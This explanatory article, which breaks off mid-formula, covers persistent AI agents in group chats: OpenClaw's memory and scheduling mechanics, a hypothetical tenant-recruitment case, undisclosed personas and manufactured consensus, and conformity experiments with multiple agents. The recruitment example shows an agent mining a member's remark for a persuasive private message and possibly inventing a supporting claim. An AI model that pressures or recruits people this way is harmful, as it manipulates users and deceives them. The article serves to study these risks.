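# AI agents in group chats: how persistent bots influence and recruit members, and what can limit them

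## How an AI agent takes part in a group chat

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, search files and take other actions over many steps. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text, including conversations. Some agents are now members of group chats on platforms such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. A persistent agent keeps running between conversations and carries stored memory from one to the next. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it up and can change it or switch it off. The operator may tell members that they are talking to an AI, or may present the agent as a person.

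In a group chat, unlike the private chats where most people first use a chatbot, everyone reads the same messages and can see how the others react. The members were also influencing each other before the agent arrived. If the group's opinions then shift, the cause could be the agent's messages, the operator's instructions, or the members' influence on each other. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the agent works and some social psychology.

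### One message through OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free software that users install on their own machines. It connects a language model the user chooses to messaging apps, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. Its documentation is public, so readers can trace how it handles a message from start to finish.

According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, when a member of a WhatsApp group posts a message, the software first checks whether the operator has permitted that group and sender. By default it blocks both until the operator lists them. It then checks whether the message mentions the agent. On most large platforms, a reply to one of the agent's earlier messages counts as a mention. A message without a mention does not trigger the model, but the software keeps it as context, up to a limit the operator sets. An agent that has been silent all day may therefore still receive the day's messages when someone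 addresses it. The list of permitted senders controls who can trigger the agent, but by default it does not filter whose earlier or quoted messages the model reads.

When a message triggers a call to the model, the software assembles a long text for it. The model keeps nothing between calls, so this text has to contain whatever makes it the same agent as yesterday. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes where that information comes from. On first launch, the operator names the agent and gives it a personality in a short dialogue. The answers go into ordinary text files: IDENTITY.md and SOUL.md hold the persona (the name, history and manner that the agent presents to others), AGENTS.md the operating instructions, TOOLS.md some conventions for using tools, and USER.md a profile of the operator. The software includes all five in the text on every turn, along with recent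 messages from the chat and, when it has them, the group's name and members.

The model then writes an answer, which by default goes straight to the group. An operator can choose a stricter mode, in which the group sees only what the model sends through a message-sending tool. A member's mention is therefore usually enough to make the agent post in the default mode, but in the stricter mode it posts only if the model calls the tool.

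The last part is memory. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". The agent writes running observations to a dated file of daily notes, and lasting facts and decisions to MEMORY.md, which the software loads at the start of a session. It sometimes saves a note because a person asks it to, and sometimes unasked, as its standing instructions encourage. Before the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, it also runs a silent extra turn that prompts the model to save what is important. A scheduled background job, which the developers call "dreaming", later reviews this material and adds some of it to MEMORY.md, favouring items that searches have turned up often and for varied queries.

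Remarks from people other than the agent's owner do not easily reach long-term memory. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a label on every entry that gives its origin as owner, agent, or untrusted. The untrusted label covers outside material, such as web pages and what non-owners say. Dreaming leaves untrusted entries out of long-term memory, but they can remain in the daily notes, where the model can find them with a search tool. The operator can also get around this barrier, because OpenClaw treats notes written into the workspace by hand as eligible for long-term memory without further checks.

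OpenClaw runs each group chat in its own session, separate from the operator's private chats, so the transcript of one does not appear in the other. But in the ordinary single-agent set-up, all these sessions share one workspace and one memory. A note from a group chat may therefore be available in private chats, and vice versa, unless the operator has prevented this.

### Turns that no message starts

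Everything up to this point waits for somebody to write. OpenClaw also has two ways of waking the model on its own.

The first is the "heartbeat". Every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, the software prompts the model to read a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed code word and the software discards the reply. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* states that by default the software sends the result of a heartbeat to nobody outside, a restriction that popular accounts of the feature tend to miss. For the agent to contact people, an operator has to name a recipient or tell the software to use the last contact. Heartbeats also run in the agent's main session unless the operator changes that, and group sessions don't have their own heartbeats.

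Scheduled tasks are the other mechanism. They run at exact times ("every weekday at seven"), can start from a blank session, and can send their results to a particular channel.

The agent can edit nearly all of this text. Shapira and colleagues note that the persona, the memory and even the operating instructions are files that the agent can modify during a conversation. These files feed every later turn, so an edit changes the agent's later behaviour, and a member who talks the agent into an edit may have changed it for everyone else in the chat. OpenClaw's security advice takes account of this sort of risk. Shapira and colleagues report that the developers do not intend the agents for use by several people at once, and advise against giving untrusted people direct access to them over a channel such as Discord.

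The six agents that Shapira and colleagues ran on shared Discord servers in February 2026 did very little with this freedom. They rarely set up scheduled tasks unless their owners told them to, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even after an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. An instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to revise because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run until a software upgrade on 10 February. Six agents on two models is a small sample, and newer models may well show more initiative, but the results are a reason to look for an operator's instruction behind any message that an agent seems to have sent on its own initiative.

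### From a remark on Monday to a message on Thursday

Suppose Marta runs an OpenClaw agent in the chat of her apartment building, where the tenants are arguing about a rent increase. She has told the agent to keep notes on who is likely to come to a meeting on Saturday. On Monday afternoon a neighbour, Jonas, writes that he would go but doesn't want to be the only one who speaks up. He doesn't mention the agent, so it stays silent. That evening another tenant asks the agent what time the meeting starts. The model now has the day's chat in its context, including Jonas's remark. It posts the time and adds to the daily notes that Jonas would come but is worried about speaking alone.

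On Thursday at nine, a scheduled task that Marta set up opens a new session and instructs the agent to write privately to everyone who is still undecided. This session contains none of Monday's chat. The agent searches the notes, finds the line about Jonas, and sends him a private message. It tells him that several neighbours are planning to speak on Saturday, so he would be in good company, and asks whether it should put his name down to speak.

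This is an attempt at recruitment, which means getting a person to join a group, bring in others, or act for a cause or a persona. Marta chose the aim and the day. Jonas supplied the consideration most likely to work on him, without meaning to. The model put the two together, and nobody had told it to do that in particular. (Whether several neighbours really are planning to speak is a further problem. The model may have read it in the chat or made it up.)

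One way to estimate how much each part contributes to the agent's influence is to remove or replace the parts one at a time. Without the scheduled task, the agent would send no message. If only the note were removed, Jonas would get a bland reminder that he would probably ignore. A different model in the same set-up might have used the note to write a gentler or pushier message. Neither Jonas nor a researcher with only the chat log can run these tests, because they need the instruction files, notes and schedule, which are on Marta's machine.

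An operator like Marta would have to arrange this. OpenClaw has an optional feature that automatically detects openings for a follow-up, such as a mention of a job interview tomorrow. But OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* describes it as off by default and confined to the channel where the remark was made, so the feature alone could not have carried Jonas's words from the group into a private chat.

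### Who decides when the AI speaks

Marta's agent spoke in the group because a tenant called on it, but ChatGPT can also join a group conversation without being called on. In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in which up to twenty people could share a conversation with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a model that follows the conversation and judges from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Members could always get an answer by writing its name. It could also react to messages with emojis, and the group could give it instructions about tone or personality. Groups could apparently choose between automatic and mention-only replies, according to a user of OpenAI's forum who cited the company's help centre in a reply to Amoomoji in *Human–Multi-AI Collaborative Group Chats*.

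OpenClaw can work in a similar way, though not by default. An agent's owner can switch a group from "mention" to "always" with a single command, and every permitted message then goes to the model.

If an agent replies only when mentioned, members decide when it takes part, and the log records who called on it and what they asked. If the model chooses when to post, its timing becomes part of its influence. It may post just after someone has wavered or before anyone else has answered, and the log will not show whether that timing came from the model's judgement, an instruction or chance.

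OpenAI was much more cautious about memory of the two. In group chats, ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory or create new memories. It could use the conversation within a thread, but it could not have written Jonas's Thursday message. In that sense, it was an AI participant but not a persistent agent.

OpenAI is retiring group chats in ChatGPT, which it says will make the product simpler. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join one since 9 July 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom and still work elsewhere for now. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) named Continua as another company working on a bot for group chats. Axios also noted that people who had never used ChatGPT might start using it because a friend had added them to a chat.

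### Four arrangements

The same model can take part in a group chat in quite different ways, and a finding about one of them may not apply to the others.

A disclosed assistant carries an AI label, so members can see which messages come from it, and it mostly answers requests. ChatGPT worked roughly this way in its group chats, and so does an OpenClaw bot that uses its own name and waits to be mentioned.

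A disclosed peer is also labeled as an AI, but it takes part as a member does, with a name, a manner, and opinions that nobody asked for. People in the group know it is an AI, but they may forget that an operator can rewrite its opinions overnight, unlike those of their other colleagues.

An undisclosed persona is an agent's account that members take for a person's. Some operators build elaborate fake profiles, but a persona can also go undisclosed because the operator never mentions the agent. On WhatsApp, OpenClaw has no separate bot user, so the agent reads and posts through the operator's own account. OpenClaw's group instructions also include a reminder to respond like a human, though in context this looks like advice on formatting. If Marta has told her neighbours about her agent, they can take that into account when they read its messages. Otherwise, Jonas will believe that Marta herself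 remembered what he said on Monday and wrote to him.

In the remaining arrangement, the group contains no agent. A member talks to a private chatbot that has no access to the group, then pastes or paraphrases its words into the chat. The member chooses what to pass on, posts it under their own name and will probably defend it if someone objects. This makes influence hard to attribute, because a person who presumably agreed with the model's words decided to spread them. A rule against bot accounts would not cover these posts.

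### Why people go along with a group

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with others. In informational influence, people treat what others say as evidence because the others may know better. In normative influence, people go along because they want to fit in, or at least not stand out. The message to Jonas gives him both reasons. If several neighbours are ready to speak, the case against the rent increase may be a good one, and he will not stand out if he comes.

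The classic demonstration of conformity is Solomon Asch's series of experiments from the 1950s. Asch put one real participant, a male college student, in a group of people who secretly worked for him. They all looked at a line on a card and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. People working alone got this wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But on twelve of the eighteen rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn, and participants went along with it about 37 per cent of the time. About a quarter of participants never did. When one accomplice gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors.

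In interviews afterwards, some participants told Asch that they had begun to doubt their own eyes. Others had been sure that the majority was wrong but had repeated its answer anyway. This second reaction is compliance, in which a person changes what they say in the group but not what they believe. In conversion, the person's private belief changes and stays changed outside the group. Deutsch and Gerard repeated the task with participants in separate cubicles who answered anonymously by pressing a button. These participants yielded less often, so part of the effect Asch found was compliance. They still made more errors than people who judged alone, so compliance apparently doesn't explain all of it.

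Asch's experiments were also a small case of manufactured consensus, in which accounts or people under common control appear to agree independently. The participant thought he faced half a dozen or more separate judgements, but Asch had scripted them all. An operator with several undisclosed personas could do the same in a chat. A single labelled assistant could not, though it might still persuade members by argument. The parallel is limited because Asch's participants sat face to face with the majority and had to answer aloud, whereas a member of a chat can stay silent.

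Groups can also shift without accomplices or an agent. In group polarisation, people who lean the same way talk together and end up leaning further that way. Part of the explanation is informational (most of the arguments they hear favour the side they already prefer) and part is normative (nobody wants to seem less committed than the rest). If a chat of angry tenants is angrier a month after an agent joined, that might have happened anyway, and researchers can only find out by comparing the chat with similar groups that had no agent.

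### Why written opinions are weak evidence

A chat log is the easiest record to get, but it shows only what people wrote. Someone who writes "fair enough, you're right" may have changed their mind, but they may also want the argument to end, be reluctant to contradict a majority, or be repeating the assistant's wording without much thought. When dissenters go quiet or leave, the remaining messages look more unanimous even if nobody has changed their mind. If the chat includes undisclosed personas, some of the opinions in the log are not those of real people.

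A private answer is better evidence of what a member believes than a public one, because there is no audience to please, although the member may still try to please the researcher. A private answer given some weeks later, away from the group and the agent, is better still, because it helps distinguish conversion from compliance. Someone who took on a belief to get along with the group has little reason to keep it once the group is gone. Public statements can also hide influence. A member may argue against an agent all evening for the sake of appearances and come to agree with it later, so that the log contains only the resistance.

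Signing a petition, sending money or turning up at Saturday's meeting takes more effort or money than typing a few agreeable words, so people are less likely to do it. But they may still do it out of politeness, so Jonas's presence at the meeting only suggests that the agent changed what he thinks about the rent. It does show that the agent recruited him, provided that he would otherwise have stayed at home.

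## One person in a chat with several AI colleagues

Researchers can separate the influence of AI agents from that of human members by putting one person in a chat where every other speaker is an AI, so that no other human in the chat can change that person's opinion. The researchers act as the operator, deciding which side the agents argue for and how many agents there are.

### Three colleagues with one opinion

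Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University published two experiments of this kind in June 2026, in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), a French press account, describes the set-up. The 360 American participants imagined that they had just started at a new company and that three colleagues had invited them to an informal chat. One colleague brought up a topic, gave an opinion and asked the newcomer for theirs. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools, and each conversation ran for five rounds of free text. Participants knew from the start that the colleagues were AI agents. In some chats all three agents defended liberal positions throughout, and in the others they all defended conservative ones.

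Afterwards GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, rated the position the participant expressed in each exchange on a scale from -2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Participants with conservative colleagues averaged +0.21 and those with liberal colleagues averaged -0.56, a gap of 0.77 points, or nearly a fifth of the scale. Both averages are fairly close to the middle, so participants as a whole did not simply repeat what their colleagues said.

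Dolan (2026) reports in *People shift their political opinions to match the room* that participants were randomly assigned to chats. Random assignment can still put a few more conservatives in one set of chats than in the other, so in the second experiment participants rated their own ideology on a five-point scale before the chat, and Mitsui and Kawamura adjusted for their answers. After the adjustment, the averages were +0.12 and -0.38, a gap of half a point.

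Prior ideology explained 22 per cent of the variance between participants in that experiment, and the political climate of the chat explained 4 per cent. Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. People's existing beliefs therefore predicted what they would write far better than the company they were in did. Still, with two groups of equal size, 4 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between their averages, which psychologists would usually call a small to medium effect. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) All these numbers come from the press account, not the paper's own tables, though they are consistent with each other.

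Actu Alt Plus describes a comparison between two partisan chats. This comparison doesn't show whether only the liberal colleagues influenced people, only the conservative colleagues did, or both did in opposite directions. Answering that would require knowing what similar people write among colleagues with mixed views.

The scoring could also have widened the gap. GPT-5.2 read whole exchanges, including the colleagues' messages. A line such as "I can see why people worry about that" is close to neutral, but a reader who has just read several messages in favour of tighter borders may take it for agreement. Human raters who saw only the participant's messages would be a good check, although they would also have trouble distinguishing agreement from politeness.

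Dolan thinks the findings suggest that what people say about politics in everyday conversation does not always match what they privately believe. That seems likely, but the difference between the two sets of chats is in what people wrote. It would be the same whether everyone had kept their private opinion or some had changed it.

### When one agent breaks ranks

All of Mitsui and Kawamura's agents agreed with each other. Soohwan Lee and Kyungho Lee, design researchers at UNIST in South Korea, varied the agreement among agents in an experiment with 127 people from the United Kingdom and the United States. They set out to separate compliance from conversion. Their main paper on the experiment is *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026). Their shorter workshop paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026),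 describes the procedure and gives most of the numbers.

Each participant chatted with three agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in one of three line-ups. In the first, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the second, one agent opposed the participant and two were supportive. The third began the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth, so all three agents opposed the participant by the end. Each participant discussed one factual claim and one question of values, such as a policy preference. Before the chat and after each of its four rounds, they set one slider for their opinion (from -50 to +50) and another for their confidence (from 0 to 100). The sliders were beside the chat, so participants could record a change of mind without telling the agents.

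On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and most. Depending on the round, participants who faced it moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations further than those whose supporters defected one by one, a medium to large effect. Lee and Lee's statistical model of all the answers implies an average movement of about 31 points out of 100 with three opponents, 24 with one and 18 where the opposition grew. (Lee and Lee write that opinions changed least in the chat with a single opponent, which is hard to reconcile with the model.) On questions of value, opinions moved less than half as far on average, and the mix of supporters and opponents had a less consistent effect.

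All of this counts movement in any direction, including further away from the agents. When Lee and Lee counted direction as well, the difference that unanimous opposition made fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). They also sorted participants by the path that their opinions took over the four rounds:

| Line-up | Question | Hardened their view | Moved towards the opposing view | Went back and forth |
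|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three opponents | Fact | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| Three opponents | Value | 7 | 6 | 28 |
| One opponent | Fact | 6 | 14 | 23 |
| One opponent | Value | 18 | 6 | 19 |
| One opponent, growing to three | Fact | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| One opponent, growing to three | Value | 18 | 3 | 22 |

In every row but one, more than half of the participants went back and forth, and even in that row they were the largest group. On factual claims, a lone opponent won over slightly more people than three opponents did. The clearest contrast is on questions of value, where about 42 per cent of participants hardened their view when they had at least some support at the beginning, against 17 per cent of those who faced three opponents from the start. There, the unanimous agents seem to have done more to keep people from hardening their views than to persuade them.

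Confidence changed differently from opinion. On factual claims, participants' confidence rose quickly when all the agents disagreed with them. When the opposition grew during the chat, confidence rose later and ended about 0.77 standard deviations higher than in the chat with one opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that people can mistake gradual agreement for accumulating evidence, even if nobody has added any. Other participants became suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why. Some also dismissed the supportive agents as yes-men and listened more to the one that disagreed.

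The evidence on conversion is weaker than the title suggests. The psychologist Serge Moscovici had earlier theorized that majorities tend to produce public compliance, while a consistent minority can produce slower, private conversion. Lee and Lee report that a persistent lone agent "sometimes" led to slower and deeper shifts, which they read as a sign of conversion. But their measures were the sliders and, at the end of the roughly half-hour session, participants' own reports of how far they had complied or changed their minds. A change of belief that lasts beyond the group is one possible explanation of those answers, but the experiment could not confirm it.

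### The same arguments from more speakers

Three agents usually make more arguments than one, so a larger group may persuade people just because it has more to say. Song, Tan and colleagues at the National University of Singapore removed this difference in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024). Participants discussed with one, three or five agents whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in the same order in every group, with either a single agent making all of them or several agents taking turns. GPT-4 added only short replies to what the participant had said. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other, and participants knew that all the agents were AIs.

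The paper reports 94 participants in one place and 93 in another, or about thirty per group. They answered five questions on each topic, on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after the conversations. When the agents disagreed with them, participants who had talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while those who had talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, a sizeable effect from having more agents make the same arguments.

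Five agents did not shift participants' answers more than three did. Participants reported the most pressure to agree when five agents spoke, but their answers did not shift reliably more than with one agent. Song and colleagues suggest that this was reactance, in which people push back when they feel someone is trying to take away a choice. But they did not measure reactance, and with thirty people per group the study could easily have missed a real effect. When participants described the experience in their own words, 37 per cent of the five-agent group said the agents had influenced them, compared with 29 per cent of the three-agent group and 18 per cent of the one-agent group. NUS Computing's summary of the study, *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), presents the backlash against five agents as a finding, but it is a hypothesis to explain an unclear result.

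A later experiment is another reason for caution about a limit of three. In *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), participants discussed two paintings with either one or five agents, and five agents shifted opinions significantly more than one did. People may well mind less when five agents disagree with them about a painting than about a public policy. The five-agent group in the Singapore study may also have been unusual, since its members averaged about 32 years old, while the other two groups averaged between 38 and 39.

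When the agents agreed with participants, the participants' opinions became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.25 with one and 0.13 with three. Only the difference between five and three agents was statistically significant. Five agreeing agents may strengthen an opinion more than one does, but the study did not confirm this.

### Topic and age

The effect of a group of agents on people's opinions varies by subject. The Singapore team found that three agents had an advantage over one on the second topic, violent video games, but found no such advantage on self-driving cars. In Lee and Lee's experiment, people changed their opinions much more on factual claims than on questions of value.

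The two teams also disagree about why people moved. The larger effect on factual claims suggests informational influence. But the Singapore participants reported more normative influence, or pressure to agree, from several agents than from one, and no more informational influence. The method could explain part of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues asked people why they had moved, and people are often poor judges of that. The study's two topics were also matters of opinion, where agreement is a weaker sign of being right.

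A comparison with the political chats suggests that agents may change what people write in the chat more than what they think. Mitsui and Kawamura found a clear difference on value-laden topics when a model scored what people wrote, while Lee and Lee found small and irregular shifts on such questions when people set a slider. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and number of participants.

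The paper has only thin evidence for NUS Computing's statement that younger participants were generally more susceptible. In the three-agent group, a person ten years younger moved about a quarter of a point more towards the agents on the second topic. Song and colleagues found no such relationship between age and opinion change with one agent or five. Younger people in the five-agent group reported more normative pressure, but this was clear on only one topic. Lower education went with more reported pressure only among people who had talked to a single agent, although Song and colleagues warn that less educated people are more vulnerable to groups of agents.

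### Why the AI label did not remove the effect

Participants in the Osaka and Singapore experiments knew they were talking to software, but what they wrote or answered still varied with the mix of agents in the chat. This happened even though the agents could not be offended, gossip afterwards or hold a grudge.

Part of the reason is that an AI label doesn't change the quality of the arguments. People can use a convincing fact about accident rates no matter who supplied it. About a third of the Singapore participants found the agents' arguments convincing even when they disagreed with them. But this share hardly changed with the number of agents, so it cannot explain why three speakers moved people further than one with the same script.

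Social habit probably explains more. Since the 1990s, researchers have found that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers even when they know they are computers. One participant in the five-agent group described the others as a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Another felt like an outsider for a split second when reading that Bella, Cody and Nathan all agreed. Only one participant (3 per cent) in the one-agent group mentioned pressure, compared with four (12 per cent) in the three-agent group and six (20 per cent) in the five-agent group. Most participants did not report pressure, though some may have felt it.

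The remark about Bella, Cody and Nathan also shows that the groups differed in more than the number of speakers. The agents praised each other's points, and a separate host agent pointed out that they agreed. Song and colleagues designed the agents to show this cohesion and think it mattered. Three agents that ignored each other might have had less effect.

People also seem to care whether an AI belongs to their group. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026), several chatbots encouraged participants to donate to the charity Save the Children. Participants reported more peer pressure (4.75 against 3.11 on average) and more conformity (4.97 against 3.27) when the chatbots presented themselves as members of the participant's group rather than as outsiders. These self-reports don't show that anyone gave more money. Still, a workplace bot that says "we"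 and uses the team's jokes may have more influence than one that sounds like an outsider.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment with mixed groups of people and AI agents. Participants resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but conformity pressure made them more willing to adopt expressions close to the group's norm. If both effects occur in a chat with several AI colleagues, labeling the agents as AI would reduce their influence but not remove it.

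An AI label also doesn't show who controls the agents, which matters a great deal for judging a consensus. Three people who agree may have reached their conclusions separately, but three agents that run on one model with one operator's instructions provide little more evidence than one agent does. In that sense, all these experiments contained a manufactured consensus, although nobody disguised the agents as people. Lee and Lee report that when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and became more attached to their original view.

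### Politeness and role play

Even if every number so far is accurate, the agents may not have influenced anybody's opinion. Participants may just have been polite, or played the part that the researchers had given them.

Mitsui and Kawamura's result is open to quite a strong objection. They asked people to imagine their first days in a new job, and new employees do not usually argue about abortion in the staff chat. A conservative participant who softens her tone among three liberal colleagues may be showing how she thinks a newcomer ought to behave. She also knows that the colleagues are AIs, so she loses nothing by being agreeable and may not feel that her answers are really hers.

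But people are polite and play roles at work too. If new employees soften their opinions in a real staff chat, the group reads the same thing whether they do it out of politeness or doubt. The experiment is therefore still evidence of compliance, or at least of how people think they would comply. The objection undermines it only as evidence that agents changed someone's mind about abortion.

Politeness explains the other two experiments less well. Lee and Lee's participants set their sliders outside the conversation, and reporting greater confidence in a factual judgement would be an unusual way to be polite. The Singapore participants gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversations. They could still have been trying to please the researchers, since anyone who has just heard several agents argue against them can guess what the study is about. But if that were the only reason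 their opinions changed, the group with five agents should have moved at least as far as the group with three. It apparently didn't, although the groups were small enough for this to be chance.

Asking participants privately a few weeks later would be a much better test, but none of the three teams reports doing so. Lee and Lee took all five measurements in a single session, and Song and colleagues list the lack of a follow-up as a limitation. In the political experiments, the scores came from the conversations, and participants answered the ideology question beforehand.

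### From half an hour to a real community

The Singapore conversations averaged about 24 minutes for both topics combined. A member of a real community may read the same agent's messages every day for a year. Longer exposure could wear people down, but it would also give them time to notice that the agent repeats itself, look up its claims or mute it. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

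Real groups also include other people, and any of them can disagree with the agents. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell greatly when someone broke the group's unanimity. An experiment in which one person faces unanimous agents is therefore probably close to the worst case. An operator could still create nearly the same conditions in a small or quiet group, where three bots may write most of the messages and people who disagree may not bother to reply.

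Other features of real groups could make the pressure stronger. Dolan points out that people in family and workplace chats expect to deal with each other again, and that others may notice if someone stays silent in a heated discussion. Nobody in the experiments would have to deal with their AI colleagues again. On the other hand, the colleagues in the political chats asked the newcomer directly for an opinion, whereas people in large chats can often say nothing about a subject.

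Researchers chose the positions that the agents in these experiments took. Mitsui and Kawamura made theirs liberal or conservative, Lee and Lee decided when an agent would change its mind, and Song and colleagues wrote the agents' arguments. If the results resemble anything outside the laboratory, it is an operator setting up several agents to push one opinion. They provide little evidence about whether agents would end up doing this by themselves. The experiments also did not test what a persistent agent could do with its memory, since none of the agents could come back a week later and remind a participant of what she had said.

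## Mixed groups of people and agents settling on shared terms

The experiments with AI colleagues put only one person in each chat. In September 2026, Lin Chen, Ziyi Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, which reports an experiment with larger, mixed groups. People and agents had to agree on a description of an abstract shape. The agents' instructions did not favour any description, so if a group adopted the agents' words, no operator had chosen them.

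### Forty rounds with one shape

The shape was a tangram, a figure of seven flat pieces that may look like a rabbit to one person and a heap of triangles to another. Each group had 24 members. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random, and both partners wrote one English sentence about the figure without seeing the other's. They then saw each other's sentences and a similarity score, which determined their pay for the round. The figure never changed, so participants could earn more by writing what their next partner was likely to write. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not whether their group had any agents or how many.

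The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can process images. Their instructions explained the game and told them to collect as many points as they could.

Chen and colleagues ran groups with 0, 3, 8, 12 and 18 agents, and three more groups in which they altered the eight agents. All 127 human participants came from universities in China. Judging from these numbers, each condition had only one group, which is the study's main weakness.

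To measure agreement, Chen and colleagues ran everyone's last sentence through a program that turns sentences into long lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. A group of 24 has 276 possible pairs, and its score is the average over all of them. (The formula also corrects for people whose style is always unusual, but the correction cancels out of the group average and affects only the error bars.)

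### Agreement fell and then recovered

| Agents' share | People | Agents | Final agreement | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 46% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | 52% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | 39% |

Compared with the all-human group, agreement was 8.0 per cent stronger with three agents, 23.1 per cent weaker with eight, 14.5 per cent weaker with twelve and slightly stronger with eighteen.

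Chen and colleagues attribute this to which side adapted to the other. When there are only a few agents, they adopt the people's way of describing the shape and help it spread. In the middle range, neither side adapts enough, and when agents are a large majority, the people adapt to them. To check this, they measured how far each side had moved by the last round towards the other side's initial language. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further than the people (0.82 against 0.58), but with so few agents the difference was not statistically significant. In the groups with more agents, the people moved significantly further than the agents.

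The 8 per cent gain is the least certain of these results. It comes from comparing one group with three agents to one group with none. Two all-human groups might easily differ by as much, for instance because somebody in one wrote "rabbit" early and it caught on. The significance tests don't settle this, because they can only use differences among members of the same group, who had all been copying each other for 40 rounds.

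Part of the dip in the middle may come from how the score is calculated. It averages over all pairs, including pairs of agents, and agents on the same model write alike from the first round. Suppose people and agents don't influence each other, and sentences match at 0.7 between two people, 0.8 between two agents, and 0.4 between a person and an agent. The score would then be 0.63 with three agents, 0.57 with eight or twelve, and 0.64 with eighteen, because mixed pairs are most common in the middle. These inputs are invented, but they produce a similar dip and recovery without anyone becoming less able to agree. They don't explain the rise with three agents, or why people moved towards the agents' language.

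### Whose words and whose ideas

The two groups that agreed most settled on very different descriptions. With three agents, the common vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit", while with eighteen it was "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated each description from the last five rounds, from 0 to 1, on how far it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen. The rating for action (sitting, running, leaning) was 0.39 with three agents and zero with eighteen. These ratings cover the people's descriptions too, so the six people in the group with eighteen agents must have largely stopped describing a creature that was doing something.

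Chen and colleagues also call the agents' descriptions less dense in information, but the difference was too small for a reader to notice, at 5.3 separate ideas per ten words against 5.4.

Chen and colleagues write that agents making up 33.3 per cent of a group contributed 60.7 per cent of its final words. The second figure already allows for the agents' share of the group, so an equal contribution would be 50 per cent, not 33.3. For every word still in use in each of the last five rounds, they compared how often agents and people had used it per head in the word's first three rounds. A score of 60.7 per cent means that agents used a word about one and a half times as often per head as people did in those early rounds. In a group that is one-third agents, they would account for about 44 per cent of the word's early uses.

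To measure influence on ideas, Chen and colleagues clustered the descriptions by meaning and scored the clusters in the same way. In the same group, the agents' score for ideas works out at about 36 per cent, which is less than an equal contribution. The agents had more than their share of influence on the wording, but the people had more influence on what the figure was supposed to be. With eighteen agents, the score for ideas reached 100 per cent.

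### Stubborn, accommodating and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues then kept the number of agents at eight and changed the agents' behaviour. They summarise the agents' influence by dividing the score for ideas by the score for words. This ratio was 0.60 for the ordinary agents.

One set of agents had instructions to keep their wording as stable as possible and make only small changes. Agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent, to about 0.48, while the ratio more than doubled to 1.30. Telling another set to imitate their partners had no clear effect on agreement, but the ratio fell to 0.34. Stubborn agents apparently had more influence over which ideas survived, but their groups agreed on less. The ratio is an indirect measure, however, because it would also rise if the agents had contributed fewer words.

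In the last variation, the eight agents ran on a much smaller version of the same model. Agreement rose to 0.725, from 0.534 with the stronger model, and the ratio fell to 0.46. Chen and colleagues think that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so it didn't steadily influence the people, who converged among themselves. This is probably only part of the explanation, because more than half of the pairs in that group included at least one agent, and the average could hardly have been so high if the agents' last sentences had been erratic. The smaller model may also have adopted the people's descriptions more readily.

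### What simple averaging would predict

A small mathematical model helps to show what is surprising about these results. Put the people's original description at position 0 and the agents' at position 1. The agents make up a share p of the group and always stay at their position, a. In every round, each person adopts whatever the partner wrote. The partner is an agent with probability p and otherwise another person, so the people's average position x changes from one round to the next like this:

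x_(t+1) = (1 − p) x_t + p a

The distance between the people and the agents shrinks by the factor 1 − p in every round. After t rounds, the people are at

x_t = a − (a − x_0)(1 − p)^t

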